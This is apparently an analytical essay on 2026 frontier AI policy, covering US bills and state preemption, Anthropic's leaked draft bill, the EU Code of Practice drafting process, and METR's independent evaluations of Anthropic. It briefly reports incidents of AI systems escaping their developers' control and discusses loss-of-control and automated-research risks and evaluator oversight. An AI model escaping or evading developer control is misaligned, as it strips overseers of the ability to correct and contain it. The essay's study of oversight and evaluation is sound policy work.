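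Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, took a similar view in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

A reform group can be right to refuse a federal bill that is better than all existing state laws, because preemption also stops laws that states have not passed yet. Suppose the group values the bill at 50, existing state laws at 30, and the further state laws it can expect in the next few years at 25. It should refuse the bill, because the state laws it could expect to have without the bill are worth 55.

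Obernolte and Trahan responded on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, when they and four colleagues from both parties introduced its frontier section as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. The new bill would override state laws only on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but those are most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws cover.

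Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that many of Trahan's fellow Democrats considered the narrower bill a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders resented her for going over their heads. Trahan had found terms Obernolte could accept before making sure her own side would approve them, the difficulty Putnam saw in international summits.

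### The Senate talks and the red-lines letter

In September attention moved to the Senate. Over the summer AI systems had escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and a researcher resigning from Anthropic had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were writing an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text, which the senators had not released. Companies and advocacy groups could each tell the staff what they wanted, but neither had a reliable way to learn what the other had asked for.

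The terms came out through leaks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Chris Lehane of OpenAI urged Congress to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had taken her concerns about the talks to social media.

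On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a list of minimum terms:

- The government must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluation of models must be mandatory.
- States must remain free to go further than federal law.

The letter accused leading AI companies of having "broken the public trust time and again". Its signers included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had both sponsored SB 53 a year earlier and accepted it without outside audits. Common Sense Media also signed, eight months after announcing a joint ballot measure with OpenAI, which is further evidence that the group was still free to oppose the company.

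The Senate bill that Reuters had described would have crossed at least the third of these lines. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated, that there was no bipartisan agreement, and that the committee could not act before the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

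Nobody has shown that the letter caused the stall. Newsquawk, a financial news service relaying the political newsletter *Punchbowl*, later reported that the three senators nearly had a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Reform groups would have supported the company on disclosure, but most would have opposed it on injunctions.

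### Anthropic's confidential draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to order the block, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

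Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

A company spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the draft required developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). That description was accurate but omitted the provisions that angered reform advocates.

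#### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", focused on the role of the courts. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. They would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell them to consider the harm of leaving it available. A judge might do so anyway, since the case would be about a risk, but a law that lists only the harms of blocking gives the developer's lawyers an advantage.

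Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

Bullock objected to the evaluators, who needed no licence, met no federal standards and certified themselves. He predicted they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, said a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

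These weaknesses would have made one another worse. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside it. If evaluators competed to be undemanding, the department would often lack the evidence it needed to win in court.

The damage thresholds deserved less criticism. Anthropic took them from California law, and *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. But the FRONTIER definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", whereas Anthropic's draft let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent. A model that might help someone build a weapon within two years could pose a material risk but not an imminent one.

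Hashim also thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, what happens when a model escapes containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Few of the critics' complaints were about those parts.

### How Anthropic explained it

Anthropic first defended the text. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bill represented the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June, and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

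Within about three days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer and more conciliatory answer, most of which Mowshowitz reprints. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared its version with a few congressional offices. He said that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

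He conceded less on blocking. He wrote that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power, but that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, which is much faster than Anthropic's proposal.

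Amodei gave his own account on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the preemption wording was too broad. He had not read the document. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in the coming months.

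Cimino and Amodei agree that Congress asked for the text and that the preemption clause went too far. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement, which endorsed the whole bill. They also explain only part of the text. A team working fast could easily write a preemption clause too broadly, but the court procedure looks deliberate, because Cimino defended its purpose and Anthropic reportedly took a similar position against injunctions in the Senate talks.

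Anthropic had a reason to want that procedure. Hashim thinks the company was focused on protecting itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. Mowshowitz writes that the government had already acted to block a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that harmed relations with American allies. He concludes that a formal power, with a quick challenge in court afterwards, would be better than the informal one. After such an episode, a company could reasonably fear abuse more than its critics did and still care about safety.

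### Why the leak did so much damage

No published account mentions a promise by Anthropic to show reform groups its drafts, so it broke no known agreement with them. But the draft did not match Anthropic's public position on preemption, which its critics had relied on.

Reform advocates could not compare that position with what the company was telling congressional offices, which weakened the penalty for inconsistency. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation between the two lobbyists could survive a round worth up to nine times the usual stakes. If a breach has only a one-in-three chance of being discovered, the expected penalty falls by two-thirds and the limit drops to three times the usual stakes. However, reform groups were also commenting privately on the Senate bill, and companies sometimes need to try out wording in confidence. Private drafting is therefore weak evidence of bad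 faith, though it makes it harder to verify that a group is being honest.

Preemption also raised the stakes of this round and threatened later ones, as landmark laws usually do. An expiry date only partly reduces the threat to later rounds. Suppose a federal law suspends dealings between the two advocates for three years. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls from 9 to about 6.6. At 0.6, it falls from 1.5 to about 0.3, which is too low to support even an ordinary promise. The three-year expiry date in the June draft would therefore have preserved some cooperation between patient opponents, but hardly any between people who expected to change jobs soon.

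The history between the two sides made the reaction stronger. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, paid to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The leaked draft would have overridden state laws of that kind.

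Part of the reaction was a reasonable change of mind. If a company only pretending to want strong rules would always write a draft like this one, and a sincere company would do so by mistake one time in ten, then an advocate who had been 80 per cent sure that Anthropic was sincere should now be 29 per cent sure. If she had given a company only a 10 per cent chance of being sincere, her estimate would fall to about 1 per cent, a change she would hardly notice. The same text from a trade association would therefore have changed few minds. Sincerity is a matter of degree, however, and an advocate would revise her opinion much less if she had thought that Anthropic both wanted safety rules and feared this particular government.

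Resentment probably contributed, as it did for the companies that sued over rules they had helped negotiate. Calvin had spent two years working on bills that Anthropic helped shape.

### Did close contact produce the revision?

A more favourable reading is that the relationship worked. The head of Anthropic's federal team answered his critics point by point within days and promised to change the clause they disliked most. A year earlier, when Calvin accused OpenAI of misusing subpoenas, a senior OpenAI executive mainly defended the subpoenas. A company that has dealt with its critics for years knows which objections are serious, and has more to lose if those critics give up on it.

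The timing counts against this reading, because the promise came after *Politico* published the draft and after Calvin, Bullock and others had publicly attacked it. There may have been private calls, but nothing in the public record shows that they led to the promise. If contact had been working well, Anthropic could have shown the text to one or two of these critics before sending it to Congress, and they would probably have found the fault in the preemption clause in an afternoon.

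Anthropic was also losing potential allies in Congress. A week before the leak, Hashim and Irwin reported that Democrats expected to do well in the November elections and that several were preparing bills without preemption. A company hoping to influence those bills had good reason to drop an overly broad preemption clause, whether or not it cared what Encode thought. Familiarity may explain why Anthropic answered quickly and in detail, but it had to answer because of the leak and the coming election. Its promise fully covered preemption but barely addressed blocking, which angered the critics at least as much.

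### Three bills without preemption

By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call that "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations and could block dangerous models.

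| Text | State laws | Who evaluates models | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overrides rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Licensed outside evaluators | Emergency power to suspend it |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending models | Self-certified evaluators, whom the company may pay | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
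| FRONTIER Act, revised | Leaves stronger laws standing | Independent verification organisations | Power to block it, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger laws standing | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Leaves stronger laws standing | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block it, and models must meet federal standards |

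Trahan wrote the revised FRONTIER Act, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote the MONITOR Act. The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy sponsored the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

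The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The centre could also require human oversight of the company's research, in effect forbidding fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

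The revised FRONTIER Act still falls short of the September letter's demand for binding federal standards, so the letter's signatories would have to drop a demand they had treated as non-negotiable to endorse Trahan's bill in its current form. She had nonetheless moved a long way toward them on state laws. That set back her work with Obernolte, who negotiated with her for months but has not formally joined the new version. She says the two are still talking.

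### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had called for a slowdown in frontier AI development in a September essay. In October, Cimino said the leaked draft was incomplete partly because Anthropic was still working out how to turn the essay's ideas into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

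Evaluators inside the companies and government power over training both go well beyond what Anthropic had been circulating a few weeks earlier. They resemble parts of the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published their draft the same week. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, repeating the charge he had made against Anthropic the year before.

Amodei also announced in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Reform advocates deciding how far to trust the company should probably give the delay more weight than the proposals, because by delaying, the company gives something up even if Congress does nothing. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

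### Pressure or trust?

Pressure explains more of the change in Congress. The incidents of the summer made the subject urgent, and state legislatures kept passing laws. Before Anthropic's draft leaked, Cantwell had released a framework that did not mention preemption, and Beyer and Jacobs had said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of preemption. So neither the leak nor Anthropic's promise to revise can have started the shift, although the outcry may have hardened it. The pressure on Trahan included advertisements in her own state.

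As in Illinois, companies also gave up less by supporting requirements they already expected to face. The Trump administration was already vetting advanced models before release, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The reformers' own documents offer little evidence for trust as an explanation. The reformers asked for government standards in September because they did not trust the companies to write the rules, and the October leak confirmed their view. If trust mattered, it was probably in the smaller bargains, such as Cimino's decision to answer his critics in detail.

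None of the three bills has passed, and Democrats will need Republican votes even after they take control of Congress in January. Adam Thierer, a free-market technology analyst, said in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about preemption. Cimino likewise wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation. The December sponsors could leave state laws alone because introducing a bill does not require those members' votes.

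## Who sits at the table when frontier AI standards are set?

A frontier AI law may require developers to manage serious risks without listing those risks or defining an adequate test. Technical standards and codes of practice supply these details. A bill must pass before the legislative session ends, but nothing forces a standards group to finish, so it can meet for years and achieve little, as the Do Not Track group did. The work is also long and technical, so taking part requires a lot of staff time even when attendance is free. A company can send an engineer who works on the subject every day, while a reform group often has to take somebody off a campaign.

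The Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations got around part of this problem. It had seats on only about 50 standards committees and relied on the standards body's fear of exposure for the rest. According to *Tripartism*, it sometimes declined a seat only "for the time being" and read the drafts and minutes instead. The committee then had to allow for a consumer representative joining later.

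Suppose a committee takes ten days a year to attend and one day to follow by reading its papers. With 500 days of staff and volunteer time, a consumer group can attend 50 committees and know nothing about the others, or attend 30 and follow another 200. If a committee would gain 10 by slipping a weak clause past the group and lose 40 in the public row if discovered, it has no reason to try when the chance of discovery is above one in four.

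The political scientist Ross Cheit, whom *Tripartism* quotes, wrote that the interest group theory of administrative law is concerned with actual participation rather than the opportunity to participate. His point has some force in technical work, because a draft rarely shows which options the committee rejected. But in his own study of American safety standards, insurers pushed for tough standards because they paid for the losses, and firms that sold safety equipment also pushed for them. A reform group with few seats can sometimes rely on such companies to make part of its case.

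### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A code of practice was meant to turn these broad duties into steps that companies could follow. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way.

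The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), some of those involved called the drafting the first attempt to turn legal rules into detailed guidelines for this kind of AI. The experts ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The first plenary took place in September 2024, and drafts followed in November, December and March. According to the European Commission, participants could comment after each draft, either in the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

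Companies had better access than other organisations to the people who wrote the text. The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. Some 350 other organisations could attend only the working-group calls and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform, other participants voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. During the calls, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources said they never received the minutes of the company workshops, despite a promise to share them.

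This arrangement kept reform advocates apart from one another as well as from the companies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. In German chemicals policy, sitting on the same committee helped opponents exchange information, but the Code's calls put hundreds of people in the same meeting with almost no way to talk to each other. Reform advocates had little chance to grow too close to industry advocates, and the relationships that could affect the text were between the companies and the chairs.

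Both sides thought they were outnumbered. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a critical paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society. Someone at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. These complaints resemble the devil shift, but Google was counting organisations and the nonprofit source was counting staff. Staff time is probably the better guide to influence when most of the organisations do not speak.

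#### The officials' answer

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission and the AI Office for comment and had received no reply when it published. The Commission has publicly described the process as inclusive and transparent. When it released the third draft, it said the chairs planned workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. The civil society workshop took place, but Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

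Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain partly defended the arrangement, saying it could count as a compromise because the Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society at all. There were also practical reasons to meet the companies separately, since they know which tests are feasible and a voluntary code needs their signatures, but these reasons do not explain why the minutes stayed private.

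According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the Commission also hired three outside organisations to support the drafting, and campaigners planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the contractors' conflicts of interest. The lead contractor, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Another, Intellera, belonged to the consultancy Accenture, and the third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The contractors mostly organised meetings and collected questions. But insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments, which could matter because 13 people had to read submissions from hundreds of organisations.

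#### What changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second and third drafts and found that several obligations were weaker in the third. The final text, published in July 2025, restored some of what the companies had removed and dropped other parts.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk for possible consideration | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, then decide whether any is systemic |
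| Copyright in data obtained from others | Due diligence on the dataset | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No specific measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, and in the third draft it did. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but there is weaker evidence that they caused the change. The chairs could have made it on legal grounds, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have decided either way.

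CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, acknowledged the chairs' work but objected that the third draft had moved fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent into an appendix of voluntary measures. In the final Code, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The reformers' results were therefore mixed, with groups worried about catastrophe doing much better than groups worried about rights, although both had attended the same meetings.

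#### The threat not to sign

The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google expressed doubts. One civil society representative described the officials' problem as giving the companies "enough to get them to sign".

How much a company can extract this way depends on how much it would cost to stay out. Suppose following the Code would cost a company 70 and proving compliance by its own methods would cost 60. The company will refuse to sign until the drafters cut the cost of the Code to 60. But if the Commission made clear that it would inspect non-signatories more closely, and this raised the cost of staying out to 80, the company would sign the Code as it stood. Reform groups might therefore have gained more by pressing for strict enforcement than by voting questions into the top ten.

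The Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, but the Commission gave little sign of wanting to use this power. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden", and the American government was pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained on 30 June that a few leading American companies were getting privileged access as the drafting came to an end.

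The chairs published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry groups mostly found the text too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies. About two dozen companies had signed by early August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The concessions in the third draft had not been enough for Meta, and nobody can tell how many of the other companies would have signed without them.

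The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that fell somewhat short of the Code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Code remains voluntary, but ignoring it is now riskier for signatories.

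### Leaving the table

Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes and propaganda, walked out of the drafting. Others stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let officials "rubber stamp" the process, but that leaving might lower the bare minimum.

The digital rights group Access Now had faced a similar choice. It belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016 to discuss good practice with academics and nonprofits. Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking and that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while the Partnership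 was working on how to explain such systems to the public.

Access Now gave up little by leaving the Partnership, whose recommendations bound nobody, and the same was true of the nine privacy organisations and scholars who left the American facial-recognition talks. Leaving the EU talks, however, meant losing the chance to comment on a text that regulators would later use. It also put less pressure on the organisers, because one departure from a process with hundreds of participants was easy to overlook. When the nine left the American talks together, the remaining participants had almost no privacy advocates to point to. A joint exit from the EU talks would have put more pressure on the organisers, but people who did not know who else was on the call would have struggled to arrange one.

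### What experts say about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. The EU Code, with its four compulsory risks, is open to the last of these criticisms. The interviewees most often mentioned these channels of influence:

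| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and shaping university research | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
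| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it changed a rule. Experts mentioned status, the channel closest to personal ties, in fewer than half the interviews. Status may matter less than lobbying, or it may be harder to notice, especially for people in the same circles. The interviews also predate the state laws and the EU Code.

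Later work has mostly developed the theory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials, who know far less than those firms, turn to them for expertise. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety practices, including evaluations, to influence the law in their favour. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Researchers can count written comments, which they can rarely do with workshop conversations.

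### Evaluators who need an invitation

If officials depend too much on what companies tell them, outside evaluators could examine the models instead, but companies hold most of the evidence and evaluators need their permission to see it. The clearest example is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR says it runs on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free usage. With so few leading developers, losing access to one would remove a large part of what METR exists to study.

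METR has criticised Anthropic, a company it depends on. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of its own models did not adequately support the report's conclusion about AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic then gave METR more access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens, the units in which companies sell model usage. Peabody Coal apparently responded to criticism by stopping its regular grant, so Anthropic's behaviour counts in Anthropic's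 favour. But Anthropic also had public commitments to keep from September, when it promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord with a similar pledge.

#### Who controls what the public reads

The terms of METR's work changed over the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

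A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the evaluator never changes a word. Suppose that 50 of every 100 reviews are critical and companies block 20 of those. Readers see 80 reviews, 30 of them critical, and conclude that evaluators find serious fault 37.5 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent. If evaluators can disclose that a company blocked or cut something, readers can at least take that into account.

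METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

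The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help its competitors, but outsiders cannot check it. Readers have to trust that METR would have objected if the redactions had distorted the conclusions, which makes METR's reputation the main safeguard. METR is also quite uncertain about the rate, and said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

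METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator.

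The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt. METR could see this because Anthropic had given it access to both versions, and an outsider could not have made the same criticism. It is still unclear whether close access will keep producing such criticism. Eleven weeks is short compared with the years over which Australian nursing-home inspectors came to know the homes they visited, and METR staff will now have what Anthropic calls "employee-like access".

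Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition but cannot do its work without the company's cooperation. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture, the consultancy that owns one of the EU Code's contractors. In early 2025 Accenture advertised itself as a key partner of Amazon and Google, both of which have invested in Anthropic. A consultancy with clients across the industry has more commercial reasons to be tactful than a nonprofit funded by donations, though this does not show that Accenture's assessment will be soft.

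### Auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, President Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for the accord they had signed in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for the internal controls on their models, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

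Officials and companies attended the meeting, and neither account names a reform group among those present. One of the task force's vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that fought California's 2024 bill. Reform advocates had asked Congress in September for mandatory independent evaluation. They got a promise of evaluation that is not mandatory, and they have no say in who conducts it.

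Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an evaluator, but developing a profession of evaluators takes longer. Assessing each of the six companies once, at the depth of METR's work at Anthropic, would take about 165 person-weeks, or a little over three years of one person's time. The companies could easily pay for that, but it is harder to find people who understand the models well enough to dispute a company's account and whose next contract does not depend on agreeing with it. The Carnegie report on California's law likewise concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Its contributors include Marta Ziosi, one of the 13 experts who led the EU Code, and several people who have since moved to AI companies, funders or government. The pool of qualified people is small, and many of them already know one another.
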